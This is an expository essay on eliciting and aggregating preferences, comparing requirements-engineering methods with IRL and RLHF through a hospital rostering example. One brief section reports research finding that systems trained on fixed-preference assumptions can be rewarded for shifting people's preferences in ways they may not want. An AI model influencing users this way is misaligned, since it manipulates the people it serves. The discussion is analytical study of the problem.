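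The first Ericsson project was a system that told managers how a mobile phone network was running. Its 14 requirements made 91 pairs, and project members compared each pair once for value and once for cost. The whole exercise took about an hour. The most valuable requirement came out about 20 times as valuable as the least, and leaving out three of the 14 would have kept 94% of the value for 78% of the cost. The other project planned the fourth release of a program that recorded phone traffic. Its 11 requirements made 55 pairs, and each set of comparisons took a little over half an hour. Eight of the 11 offered 95% of the value for 75% of the cost.

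On the first project, however, the consistency ratio was 0.18 for both value and cost. Karlsson and Ryan attribute this to errors of judgement, say that ratios above 0.10 are common in practice, and use the priorities anyway. Experienced project members made the comparisons in place of customers, so some of the inconsistency may have come from guessing what customers wanted.

### A cycle

Now suppose the manager still rates A three times as good as B and B three times as good as C, but rates C three times as good as A. The table is:

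| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| **C** | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Every row and column adds up to 4.33, so each roster gets a third of the value. λ is also 4.33, which makes the consistency index 0.67 and the consistency ratio 0.67/0.58, or about 1.15. Random ratings would give a ratio of 1 on average, so hers are slightly less consistent than random ones. An analyst who sees this should ask her about her ratings.

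If she had rated all three rosters as equally good, each would again have received a third of the value, but the ratio would have been zero. AHP therefore distinguishes an indifferent manager from one whose judgements conflict, even though their priorities are the same.

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the cycle also gives the three rosters equal scores, but it has no second number to show the inconsistency. A single round of choices wouldn't reveal much, because someone who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time (two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles). If the manager made the same three choices ten times in a row, coin tossing would be a very poor explanation, but the fitted scores would still be equal. Developers could find the problem by comparing the model's predictions with the raw data, since the model predicts that A beats B half the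 time and A in fact always wins. An optimiser that uses only the scores will treat the rosters as interchangeable, and the manager will think that another roster is three times as good as whichever one it picks.

When the analyst asks, the cycle may turn out to have a sensible explanation. Suppose the manager cares about cost, fairness and weekend cover, and ranks the rosters like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
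|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | A | B | C |
| **Fairness** | B | C | A |
| **Weekend cover** | C | A | B |

If she prefers whichever roster is better on two of the three counts, she will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. She has a clear view of how each roster does on every count but hasn't decided how much each count matters, so the analyst can ask about that directly instead of asking her to compare more whole rosters.

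A low consistency ratio does not guarantee that the priorities are right. Some of Karlsson and Ryan's participants lost their place and went back to check that their answers agreed with earlier ones. People who do this give more consistent answers, but they may be remembering what they said rather than reconsidering what they want.

### Asking fewer questions

Comparing every pair of requirements quickly becomes impractical as the list grows. Karlsson, Olsson and Ryan (1997) calculate in *Improved Practical Support for Large-scale Requirements Prioritising* that 200 requirements would need 19,900 comparisons. At the one to four comparisons a minute they observed, this would take one person roughly two to eight working weeks. They also report that fatigue can affect later answers, so it may cause some of the inconsistency measured in a long session.

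One suggestion is to stop asking for comparisons before the person has compared every pair. If A is twice as expensive as B, and B is three times as expensive as C, a program can infer that A is six times as expensive as C. In principle, n − 1 well-chosen comparisons are enough to rank n requirements. One stopping rule ends the questions once another answer would change the priorities by less than a set percentage.

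However, n − 1 comparisons can never contradict one another. If the ward manager compares only A with B and B with C, the program will calculate that A is nine times as good as C. Asked to compare A and C directly, she would have said that C is three times as good as A. Only that "redundant" comparison could have revealed the cycle. Preference datasets for language models have a similar gap, because the same person seldom judges the same output twice.

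CBRank (case-based ranking) uses machine learning to reduce the number of comparisons stakeholders have to make. Paolo Avesani, Anna Perini, Angelo Susi and their colleagues developed it in work published from 2005 to 2013. Stakeholders compare a sample of the pairs of requirements, and a learning algorithm estimates the rest of the ranking from their answers and from known attributes of the requirements, such as estimated cost. CBRank is a small-scale preference learner built for requirements analysts.

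*Tool-Supported Requirements Prioritization. Comparing the AHP and CBRank Methods* (Perini, Ricca and Susi, 2009) tested both methods with 23 experienced people and 20 requirements from a real project. A full AHP comparison of 20 requirements takes 190 judgements. Participants found CBRank easier and faster, and most preferred it overall. AHP was more accurate, but the two rankings were very similar, so CBRank looks like the better choice for a team that only needs to decide what to build next. The trial is less useful for inconsistent stakeholders, because accuracy is measured against a correct order, and there isn't one for the manager whose preferences form a cycle.

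### Mistakes and wants

AHP treats inconsistency as error around a true set of priorities, and most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) treats inconsistent behaviour the same way. But a program that watches a person act has to decide which actions were mistakes. Suppose the charge nurse puts a training afternoon on every month's roster and cancels it whenever the day comes. Her behaviour would be the same whether she wants the training but gives in to the pressure of a busy ward, or doesn't want it and schedules it only because the hospital expects to see it on the roster.

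Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this kind of ambiguity is much worse than it looks. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns her wants into actions, including all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour, or policy π, is the result:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. For any reward function whatsoever, some planner produces exactly the behaviour that the observer sees. The simplest proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. As well as the two reasonable explanations of the cancelled training, the same rosters fit these:

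- The charge nurse wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- She wants to perform exactly the actions that she does perform, each for its own sake, and always succeeds.
- She wants the opposite of all that, and always does the worst thing by her own standards.

More observation won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the environment and can predict everything the charge nurse will do. By contrast, the developers could learn how much she would pay for an experienced nurse by watching what she does when prices are higher. The problem is also serious, because whatever the program does, some reward function compatible with the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

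When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any explanation of the charge nurse has to generate her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The three absurd explanations each add only a few lines to that program, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A reasonable explanation is longer because it also has to record which of her actions were mistakes. We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a reasonable explanation from its mirror image, in which she wants the reverse and plans in reverse, because reversing both adds almost nothing to the program.

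The length of a program depends on the computer language, and one can invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann admit this and claim their result only for "reasonable" languages, which nobody has defined. Still, their argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who hopes that simplicity will separate mistakes from wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers have to build in "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about people's rewards or planning that no observation can establish.

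People evidently make such assumptions. The charge nurse's colleagues can often tell when she has made a mistake, and they often agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that humans share normative assumptions, which developers might be able to identify and use. An analyst relies on such assumptions whenever she asks, "Did you mean to cancel the training?" and believes the answer. In principle the answer is only more behaviour, which could also come from a planner that always lies. The analyst doesn't consider that possibility unless something makes her suspicious.

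Other researchers have tried to build particular biases into the model of choice. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 2015 work by Evans and colleagues that infers a person's preferences together with her tendency to plan only a short way ahead or to overvalue immediate rewards. Such a model could explain the cancelled training, but only if the developers thought to include the right bias. A more ambitious approach is to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann mention one attempt that assumed people are close to noisily rational and also trained the planner on examples where the reward was already known. These assumptions are reasonable, but they come from the developers, not from the behaviour.

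One might also be able to treat apparent mistakes as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and memory, in the conditions in which humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone could do this in practice. They add that it would require assuming human goals are roughly those of evolution, which they consider certainly false.

### How wrong can a model of choice be?

If developers must make some assumption about planning, they need to know how much harm a slightly wrong one would do. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when a learner is wrong about the process that produced the behaviour, even if it has unlimited data. A model is robust to an error if the learner still infers a reward function equivalent to the true one. They define "equivalent" in two ways: both rewards have the same best policies or, more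 strictly, both put all possible policies in the same order.

A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model assumes that people make mistakes but are more likely to choose better actions. On the weaker definition, it tolerates any pattern of mistakes in which the person tries every action sometimes and chooses the best actions most often. The program may therefore still learn what is best from a charge nurse whose mistakes are frequent and oddly distributed, but it will learn the wrong lesson from one who wants the training and cancels it nine times out of ten.

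Skalse and Abate (2024) show that the Boltzmann model meets even the stronger definition when developers misjudge how reliably a person chooses. If developers think the charge nurse wavers more than she does, they will overestimate all her rewards by the same factor, and the order of the policies won't change.

Other errors can do unlimited damage. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that wide classes of models tolerate no error at all in the discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count, or in the description of how actions change the world. Potential shaping shows why a small error in γ matters. If a person's γ is 0.94, adding 0.94Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward leaves her behaviour unchanged, whatever Φ is. A program that uses 0.95 will not treat the two reward functions as equivalent, because with that γ the addition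 amounts to subtracting 0.01Φ(s′) from each reward. In a state where Φ is 1,000, the difference is ten points, and nothing in her behaviour limits how large Φ can be.

This is a worst case. Developers can exclude very large values of Φ with a prior that favours small rewards, as Ng and Russell's algorithm in effect does, but such a prior is another assumption about the charge nurse. The discount factor is also hard to establish for someone whose patience varies. The charge nurse who schedules training for next month and cancels it on the day seems to have a different γ when she plans than when she acts.

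### Wants that form in conversation

So far the charge nurse has had a reward function, even if she pursued it badly. Goguen and Linde reject the equivalent assumption about software clients, that a client has a "pre-existing mental model of the desired system" for the analyst to extract. In their view, the client knows the organisation's needs, the requirements team knows what is technically possible, and they have to combine this knowledge in conversation to produce the requirements. They compare this to designing a house, where clients may want to look at models and explore alternatives, and may change their minds once they see the possibilities more clearly.

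Learning what a requirement costs can also change people's minds. Karlsson, Olsson and Ryan observe that a requirement may become less appealing if it is more expensive than people expected, and more appealing if it is cheaper. If the ward manager ranked the requirements before anyone estimated their costs, her ranking may therefore be out of date by the time the developers start work, even though she made no mistake.

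Prototypes give people something to react to before they have to decide. A prototype can be a few screens drawn on paper, a program with most of the functions missing, or a person behind the scenes doing what the software will do. Some teams throw the prototype away after learning from it, and others develop it into the product. On the ward, the developers might produce one week's roster by hand and let the nurses try to swap shifts. A nurse who had never thought about swaps might discover that she cares a lot whether her colleagues can see why she asked for one. The airline staff who approved the plan of a table extension, then found they couldn't share documents at it, might have noticed the problem if they had tried a cardboard version first.

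A prototype also influences the wants it helps to form. If the nurses see only a calendar view, they will probably ask for improvements to the calendar. Showing them two or three very different designs reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because somebody still chose the designs.

### Answers without preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of research on surveys and judgement to argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has neglected this problem. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question at different times often gave unrelated answers, which suggests that many had no opinion to report. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later work found that, when asked for a preference, people often construct one from whatever comes to mind. They may choose A over B but give B the higher rating,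 or respond differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality".

To look for these effects in RLHF, Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets in which people had rated AI outputs or prompts on a 100-point scale. In one, PRISM, the same annotator had rated nearly identical exchanges in 683 cases, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them. They then examined 44 cases of inconsistent ratings for identical exchanges. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task, and only one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

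The evidence that the ratings are inconsistent is stronger than the case for classifying them as non-attitudes or constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues separate the two largely by content, reasoning that nobody has cause to hold a strong view about a routine greeting. Their finding that all the inconsistent ratings of generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows partly from the definition. The 44 cases also don't show how often people are consistent, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

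Wording affected the ratings in the other dataset, PluriHarms, where annotators rated how harmful prompts were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language. Among pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Someone could reply that this is ordinary noise. If a nurse chooses roster A in 75% of comparisons with B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a lead of about 1.1 points, and the variation helps measure how weak her preference is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when she is weighing real considerations, such as more free weekends against fewer nights. They object when she has no preference, or when her choice depends on which roster appears first, because either can also produce the same 75%.

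They also reject the view that the errors will cancel out, because the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms gave harm ratings that were about 13 points lower on average. This evidence is suggestive, but high ratings could instead produce the consistency, since an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Carelessness probably explains some of the inconsistency, although Ghafouri and colleagues report that people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent.

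Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating some questions and rewording others to check whether the answers are consistent. Developers would then discard non-attitudes, improve the questions behind constructed preferences, and train on the stable answers. But consistency checks can't detect an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developers meant "informative". The researchers acknowledge that it's still an open question whether filtering produces better reward models.

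### Training people to fit the model

Developers can also try to make people's answers fit the model of choice, rather than changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple game in which players drive a vehicle around a grid. They wanted people to judge pairs of short clips by one of two standards. "Partial return" is the total reward collected during the clip. "Regret" is how far the decisions in the clip fell short of the best ones available. On the ward, a week that went well because nobody fell ill, even though the charge nurse had made poor decisions, would have a high partial return and high regret.

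Most RLHF methods assume that people judge by partial return, although earlier work by Knox and colleagues found that regret describes people's choices better. The experiments compared groups that received some form of guidance with groups that received none:

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
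| Taught people to apply the standard | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Small but significant | Small, not significant |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage judgements by partial return, and which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage judgements by regret. In a later version of the game that involved chance, they kept the decision-making question and added "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the reward in the clip. Neither question shifted people significantly towards its intended target, but the new one unintentionally shifted them significantly towards regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the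 failure in the third row was due to fatigue, because people had to learn a difficult calculation and then a new game.

The program usually learned a better reward function when people's answers fit the assumed model better. However, teaching people to judge by partial return made their answers fit that model, and the program still learned a poor reward function.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward. In the experiments this was true almost by design, because participants had learned the value of every coin and obstacle before they judged any clips. A nurse comparing two rosters has no such list of points. If she has no settled view, asking which roster reflects better decision-making may lead her to form a different preference than asking which she would rather work. The results do show that developers can't treat the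 wording of a question as neutral. The researchers' approach is also the opposite of that of Goguen and Linde, who want analysts to learn the categories people already use.

### When the system changes what people want

A question influences someone for a few minutes, but a system that people use every day can influence them for years. Suppose the nurses now value a month of eight-hour shifts at 5 points and a month of twelve-hour shifts at 2. After three months of twelve-hour shifts, they would get used to the extra days off and value them at 8. Over a year, keeping the eight-hour shifts totals 60 points. Switching totals 3 × 2 + 9 × 8, or 78 points, if the program scores each month by what the nurses want at the time, but only 24 if it scores the whole year by what they want now.

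A program that maximises the nurses' approval over the year will therefore impose a pattern they dislike at first, because they will come to like it. This may be good if the new pattern suits them and they couldn't have known without trying it, as with a prototype. It looks worse if they have merely stopped expecting anything better, though their scores are the same in both cases.

Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with a version of the Markov decision process in which the reward function can change and the system's actions can affect how it changes. They show that methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways those people may not want. A shorter planning horizon can help. On the ward, switching becomes worthwhile only after six months, so a program that plans less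 far ahead will keep the eight-hour shifts. But it will also reject every other change that takes that long to become worthwhile.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of serving someone whose preferences change. They find that each definition either permits influence that seems undesirable or makes the system too cautious, and they suggest there may be no straightforward solution. The difficulty is partly philosophical, since someone has to decide whether the nurses' present or later wants should count. Analysts also face this difficulty whenever a new system changes the work, but they can at least describe the expected change to the nurses and ask whether they want to try it.

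### Living with inconsistency

Bashar Nuseibeh, Steve Easterbrook and Alessandra Russo argued in *Making Inconsistency Respectable in Software Development* (2001) that teams should often record an inconsistency in the requirements and leave it alone for a while. They observed that practitioners already did this, while much research tried to remove every inconsistency as soon as somebody found it. Zave and Jackson's relation, however, works only if the statements are consistent.

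They argue that an inconsistency often appears where people don't yet know enough. A team that resolves it at once has to choose before the missing information arrives, and the repair may be more trouble than the inconsistency would have been. They recommend finding out what kind of inconsistency it is and how much harm it could do before deciding whether to resolve it, ignore it, postpone it, work around it, or make it less serious. Someone has to keep watching any inconsistency the team leaves in place, because a harmless contradiction in an early document can become a serious one in a finished program.

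The ward manager whose preferences form a cycle may not be able to say how much fairness matters compared with weekend cover. The analyst could write down all three of her comparisons, with her reasons, and postpone the choice. The ward might use roster A for a month and roster C for the next, and the analyst could ask her again once she has seen what poor weekend cover is like. But the analyst can't postpone the choice if the program has to guarantee a minimum level of weekend cover from the first day.

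Value learning has no obvious place for such a note. A standard reward model gives every roster one score, so it turns the manager's conflicting choices into a tie. Bayesian IRL does better in one respect, because it keeps a probability for each possible reward function instead of choosing one too early. However, those probabilities describe the developers' uncertainty about a person who is assumed to have a single reward function. Equal probabilities for "she cares most about fairness" and "she cares most about weekend cover" imply that one is already true and more evidence would show which, but neither is true yet of a manager who is torn between the two.

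## Whose wants count when stakeholders disagree?

The ward manager who is torn between fairness and weekend cover can settle the matter herself. But if she wants fairness and the charge nurse wants weekend cover, there may be no roster that suits both, even if each of them is consistent. Somebody then has to decide whose wants count, and how much. Requirements engineers usually choose who takes part and let those people negotiate. Value learning usually relies on aggregation, which uses a fixed rule to combine many people's preferences into one ranking or score.

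### Finding the stakeholders

A project can leave people out before anyone has disagreed. Boehm, Bose and colleagues (1994), in *Software requirements as negotiated win conditions*, complained that the usual methods considered only developers, users and customers, and often neglected the people who test a system, maintain it or connect it to other systems, and sometimes the general public. For the roster program, these neglected stakeholders would be the IT staff who will have to update it, the payroll office whose software reads its output, and the patients.

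Even the customer can be hard to identify. *Requirements Interaction Management*, a survey by Robinson, Pawlowski and Volkov of how requirements affect one another, cites a 1993 study in which analysts said they needed to talk to actual users but had trouble getting access to them. One department might claim to be "the" customer while another made the final decision to buy. An analyst therefore has to revise the list of stakeholders throughout the project.

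No analyst knows every stakeholder on a large project, so *StakeRare* (Lim and Finkelstein, 2012) asks the first few to recommend other people and roles that the project should consult. The method builds a social network from these recommendations and ranks people's influence on the project by their positions in it. Each stakeholder then rates an initial list of requirements, and collaborative filtering, the technique behind many shopping recommendations, suggests further requirements for her to consider. If a night nurse's ratings resemble those of five colleagues who all want a limit on late changes, the program will show her that requirement too. In this respect StakeRare is a small preference learner, like CBRank.

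StakeRare doesn't treat everyone equally. *SAFFRON* (2018), which builds on the method, gives its formulas. If the lowest-ranked role has rank m, then:

influence of a role = (m + 1 − rank of the role) / (sum of the same quantity over all roles)

The method divides influence within each role in the same way, then multiplies the role's influence by each person's share of it to get that person's influence on the project. A requirement's importance is the sum of everyone's ratings, each multiplied by the rater's influence.

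Suppose the manager's role ranks first in the network, the charge nurse's second and the staff nurses' third. Their shares of the influence are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. On a scale from 1 to 5, the manager rates "the newest nurses don't work every Christmas" 1, the charge nurse rates it 2, and three staff nurses each rate it 5. The manager rates a running display of the budget 5, the charge nurse rates it 3, and the staff nurses each rate it 1. StakeRare gives the Christmas requirement an importance of 2.0 and the budget display about 3.7. A plain average over the five people would have put the Christmas requirement ahead, at 3.6 to 2.2. StakeRare's figures would be the same if a hundred staff nurses had given these ratings instead of three, because all the staff nurses together share one sixth of the influence.

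Lim and Finkelstein tested the method on a project for a system with 30,000 users, using surveys and interviews of 87 stakeholders. They report that it predicted stakeholders' needs accurately and produced a more complete and more accurately prioritised list than the project's existing method, in much less time. The gain in completeness is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. As in the CBRank trial, accuracy can only be measured against a correct order, and when stakeholders disagree, that order depends on whose ratings count for more.

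Other tools also assume that some stakeholders should count for more. *SRPTackle*, a later method for setting priorities, lists "insufficient prioritisation of participating stakeholders" among the faults of its predecessors. Giving some people more weight can be sensible, since a hospital's legal adviser knows more than most people about what the law requires. But the people colleagues recommend are likely to be prominent already. A healthcare assistant who started last week may be missing from the network, and a patient who will spend one night on the ward next spring is almost certainly missing from it.

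Using records instead of recommendations doesn't solve this problem. *A Method for Identification and Ranking of Requirements Sources* (2023) describes a shift from opinions towards usage and sensor data as sources of requirements. A nurse who gave up on the program after a week because it never let her swap a shift will leave very little usage data.

### Negotiating win conditions

Boehm's WinWin method starts from his Theory W, "Make everyone a winner". *From Requirements Negotiation to Software Architectural Decisions* lists the method's four kinds of record: win conditions, issues, options and agreements. On the ward, a negotiation over Christmas might go as follows.

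First, each stakeholder states her win conditions, or conditions for success. The senior nurses want to keep choosing their Christmas leave first. The newest nurses want to stop working every Christmas. The charge nurse wants an experienced nurse on duty every night, and the manager wants to keep holiday pay within the budget.

Next, the group looks for issues, which are conflicts between win conditions. If the senior nurses choose first and all choose to have Christmas off, the newest nurses have to work it, and the charge nurse has no experienced nurses to put with them. The manager's condition doesn't conflict with any of the others yet.

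The group then proposes options for each issue. Someone suggests double pay for volunteers, which creates a new issue with the budget. Someone else suggests taking turns. When the analyst asks the senior nurses why they want to choose first, several say they have to book flights by August. This leads to a third option: each nurse gets either Christmas or New Year off, the senior nurses choose which by July, and nobody works the same holiday two years in a row.

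If everyone accepts that option, the group records an agreement and links it to the issue and the win conditions. Otherwise people can propose more options or revise what they asked for. The negotiation is complete when agreements cover all the win conditions and no issue remains open.

None of the stakeholders started with the third option in mind. *Developing groupware for requirements negotiation* makes finding such options central to its approach, which fits Goguen and Linde's view that requirements take shape in conversation. An aggregation rule, by contrast, can only select from options that somebody has already listed.

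WinWin gives less guidance on how a group should choose when several options remain and each suits somebody. *Requirements Negotiation Using Multi-Criteria Preference* fills this gap by having stakeholders score the options against several criteria before they agree. This adds some aggregation of preferences to the negotiation, but stakeholders can still reject the result.

Boehm and Egyed (1998) studied project groups that were developing multimedia archives for libraries. The groups negotiated requirements in a version of the WinWin software that recorded what they did. Most of the win conditions were uncontroversial, in that they never became part of an issue. This suggests that a group can save its discussion time for a minority of the requirements.

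It is harder to say how well the method copes with bitter disagreement. In *Analysis of system requirements negotiation behavior patterns*, roughly 35 teams of three played the user, the customer and the developer of a library information system. Each team received suggested goals and options and was encouraged to invent more. Unlike a nurse who agrees to work over Christmas, someone playing a customer doesn't have to live with the consequences of giving up a goal.

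### Conditions under which goals clash

The conflict over Christmas is obvious as soon as people state their win conditions. Other goals are compatible almost all the time, so nobody notices a problem until an unusual week. *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998) sets out a framework for handling inconsistencies that arise when analysts elicit goals from several stakeholders. Analysts using it look for a boundary condition, a situation in which two normally compatible goals cannot both be achieved.

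Take two goals on the ward:

- **R1:** An experienced nurse works every night.
- **R2:** Nobody works more than three nights in a row.

Both are easy to meet with six experienced nurses. Now let B be the condition that only one experienced nurse is available for four nights running. With K for domain knowledge, as before:

K, B, R1, R2 ⊢ false

R1 puts her on all four nights and R2 forbids the fourth, so no roster satisfies both. Dropping either goal removes the contradiction. The analyst finds B by working backwards, asking what would have to be true for the goals to contradict each other. Robinson and colleagues suggest that this kind of search might have prevented the Warsaw landing accident, if someone had asked when the rules for braking in the air and on the ground could clash and had thought of a waterlogged runway.

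The analyst then estimates how likely B is and how much harm it would do. Robinson and colleagues accept that a team can postpone the analysis of a very unlikely condition. On a ward with six experienced nurses, a winter flu outbreak is enough to cause B, so the stakeholders should decide in advance what to do about it. They can weaken R1, so that an experienced nurse on the next ward counts if she can arrive within five minutes, or weaken R2 to allow a fourth night followed by three days off. They can also replace R1 with another way to keep patients safe, such as closing beds, or make B less likely by arranging agency cover.

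A reward function also resolves this conflict, possibly without anyone realising. If it deducts 10 points for a night without an experienced nurse and 8 for a nurse's fourth night in a row, the program will roster an experienced nurse for a fourth night rather than leave the shift without one. Those weights may come from five years of rosters in which the conflict never arose, so the charge nurse never had to choose.

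### One score for a hundred nurses

Because RLHF usually fits one reward model to all its annotators, it treats a disagreement between two people in the same way as one person's wavering. Suppose the hospital uses it to choose a rule for Christmas leave for 100 nurses, who rank three rules as follows:

| | 51 senior nurses | 49 newer nurses |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | A: senior nurses choose their leave first | B: everyone takes turns |
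| **Second** | B: everyone takes turns | C: a new lottery every year |
| **Third** | C: a new lottery every year | A: senior nurses choose their leave first |

Each nurse compares every pair once and always picks the rule she ranks higher. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, for 102 wins. B gets 49 wins against A and all 100 against C, for 149. C gets 49 wins, all against A.

When all pairs come up equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by their total wins. With C's score set to 0, the best fit gives A about 0.8 and B about 1.5, so the hospital will choose B, although a majority of the nurses prefer A. The fitted scores predict that A would win only 33% of its comparisons with B, but it won 51%.

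These totals match the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by points. With three options, each voter gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that standard preference learning follows this rule when it pools people whose differences are not among the model's inputs. Developers who use it this way have in effect adopted a voting system, even if they have never thought about voting. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes the result as an interpretation of the usual Bradley–Terry fit.

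The result also depends on choices that look purely technical. If the hospital had left out the lottery, A would have won by 51 to 49, so B won only because the hospital included an option that every nurse considers worse than B. If the developers had kept the lottery but never asked anyone to compare it with B, A would have scored slightly higher than B and C, which would have tied. If they had taken a majority vote on each pair before fitting, A would have won two contests, B one and C none, so A would have scored highest. Milne and Maiden's warning about people who control the agenda therefore applies to whoever chooses the options and the pairs.

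### When B is a fair compromise

B can still be the better choice. Nobody ranks it last, and every nurse prefers it to the lottery. Suppose the three rules are worth these amounts to the nurses:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **51 senior nurses** | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| **49 newer nurses** | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Majority rule would have chosen A, which averages 5.1, over B, which averages about 9.5. B looks like a fair compromise, because the senior nurses lose only one point each by taking turns and the newer ones gain a great deal.

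Now suppose the senior nurses have young children and can't find childcare at Christmas, while most of the newer ones don't mind working it:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **51 senior nurses** | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| **49 newer nurses** | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |

Everyone's ranking is the same as before, so B still wins the Borda count. But B is now worth only 5.4 on average and A is worth 9.5. Choosing B satisfies a mild preference and leaves a strong need unmet.

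If the nurses' choices varied as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, they would partly reveal how strong the nurses' preferences are. In the first table, a senior nurse would choose A over B only 73% of the time, because A is worth just one point more to her. In the second, she would choose A practically every time. But a three-point difference already gives 95%, and the probability can't exceed 100%, so a nurse who would have to resign under one of the rules can have hardly more influence than a nurse who would be annoyed.

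Rights need separate treatment. Suppose three of the hundred nurses have epilepsy, and night shifts trigger their seizures. If B makes them work nights in turn and only A lets them refuse, then choosing B overrides their right to safe work, however many points it wins. A majority vote would protect them this time, but only by luck, because A would lose if two nurses changed their minds. An analyst would record the exemption as a requirement that every rule must satisfy before anyone ranks the rules, so that the three nurses wouldn't have to win a vote.

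### Voting theory for reward models

Social choice theory studies rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that AI developers should use it to deal openly with disagreement. Dai and Fleisig agree that the theory helps, but point out that RLHF differs from an election. In the usual theory, every voter ranks every candidate on a short list. A chatbot can give endlessly many answers, so each annotator sees only a tiny sample, and the reward model has to score answers that nobody has seen. The annotators also may not represent the people who will use the system.

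Dai and Fleisig divide the work into two problems: generalising from known preferences to new outputs, and combining the preferences of people who disagree. They think RLHF research has concentrated almost entirely on the first. A reward model could predict pooled choices on new rosters extremely well and still reproduce the Borda count's treatment of the 51 nurses.

One way to judge a voting rule is by axioms, conditions that any acceptable rule should meet. Unanimity requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the rule must rank the first above the second. Condorcet consistency requires that an option win if it beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, so the score that chose B fails Condorcet consistency.

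Dai and Fleisig adapt these axioms to systems that must score unseen options. Their version of Condorcet consistency requires the option that the population values more on average to score higher. They say this captures majority preference, but an average can disagree with a majority. In the first table of values, most nurses prefer A but B has the higher average value, so their version would require B to score higher. Choosing an axiom that looks technical may therefore also mean deciding whether a minority's strong preferences should outweigh a majority's weaker ones.

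*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge et al., 2024) shows that the Bradley–Terry model and a broad class of related models fail basic axioms, including unanimity. All 100 nurses preferred B to C, and B got the higher score, but unanimity can fail when the same weighted sum of features has to score every option, as it must if the model is to judge new ones. The weights that best fit most comparisons can then put two options in an order that everybody rejects. The paper also presents rules that satisfy stronger axioms under this restriction.

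Another approach measures how much worse off a rule can leave people. Distortion, as Dai and Fleisig explain it, compares the chosen option with the best one, in the worst case over all the hidden values that would have produced the same votes. In the second table, the hospital sees only the rankings and picks B, which is worth 5.4 on average. A is worth 9.5, about 1.8 times as much.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz et al., 2025) applies this idea to language models. It assumes that each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model. The more decisively people choose, the less their choices reveal about how strongly they feel, and the worst-case loss of even the best method grows in proportion to this decisiveness. RLHF does worse. When training also keeps the system close to its starting point, RLHF's loss can grow exponentially or without limit, depending on which pairs developers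 have people compare. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy can beat in a head-to-head vote, achieves the best possible guarantee. The results for both methods concern the worst case, so they don't show how much a typical chatbot's users lose.

Arrow's theorem proves that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable axioms. Dai and Fleisig warn against concluding that public input is hopeless. Which axioms matter depends on the decision, so the hospital may reasonably use one rule to choose the colour of the uniforms and another for decisions about Christmas.

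### Keeping groups separate

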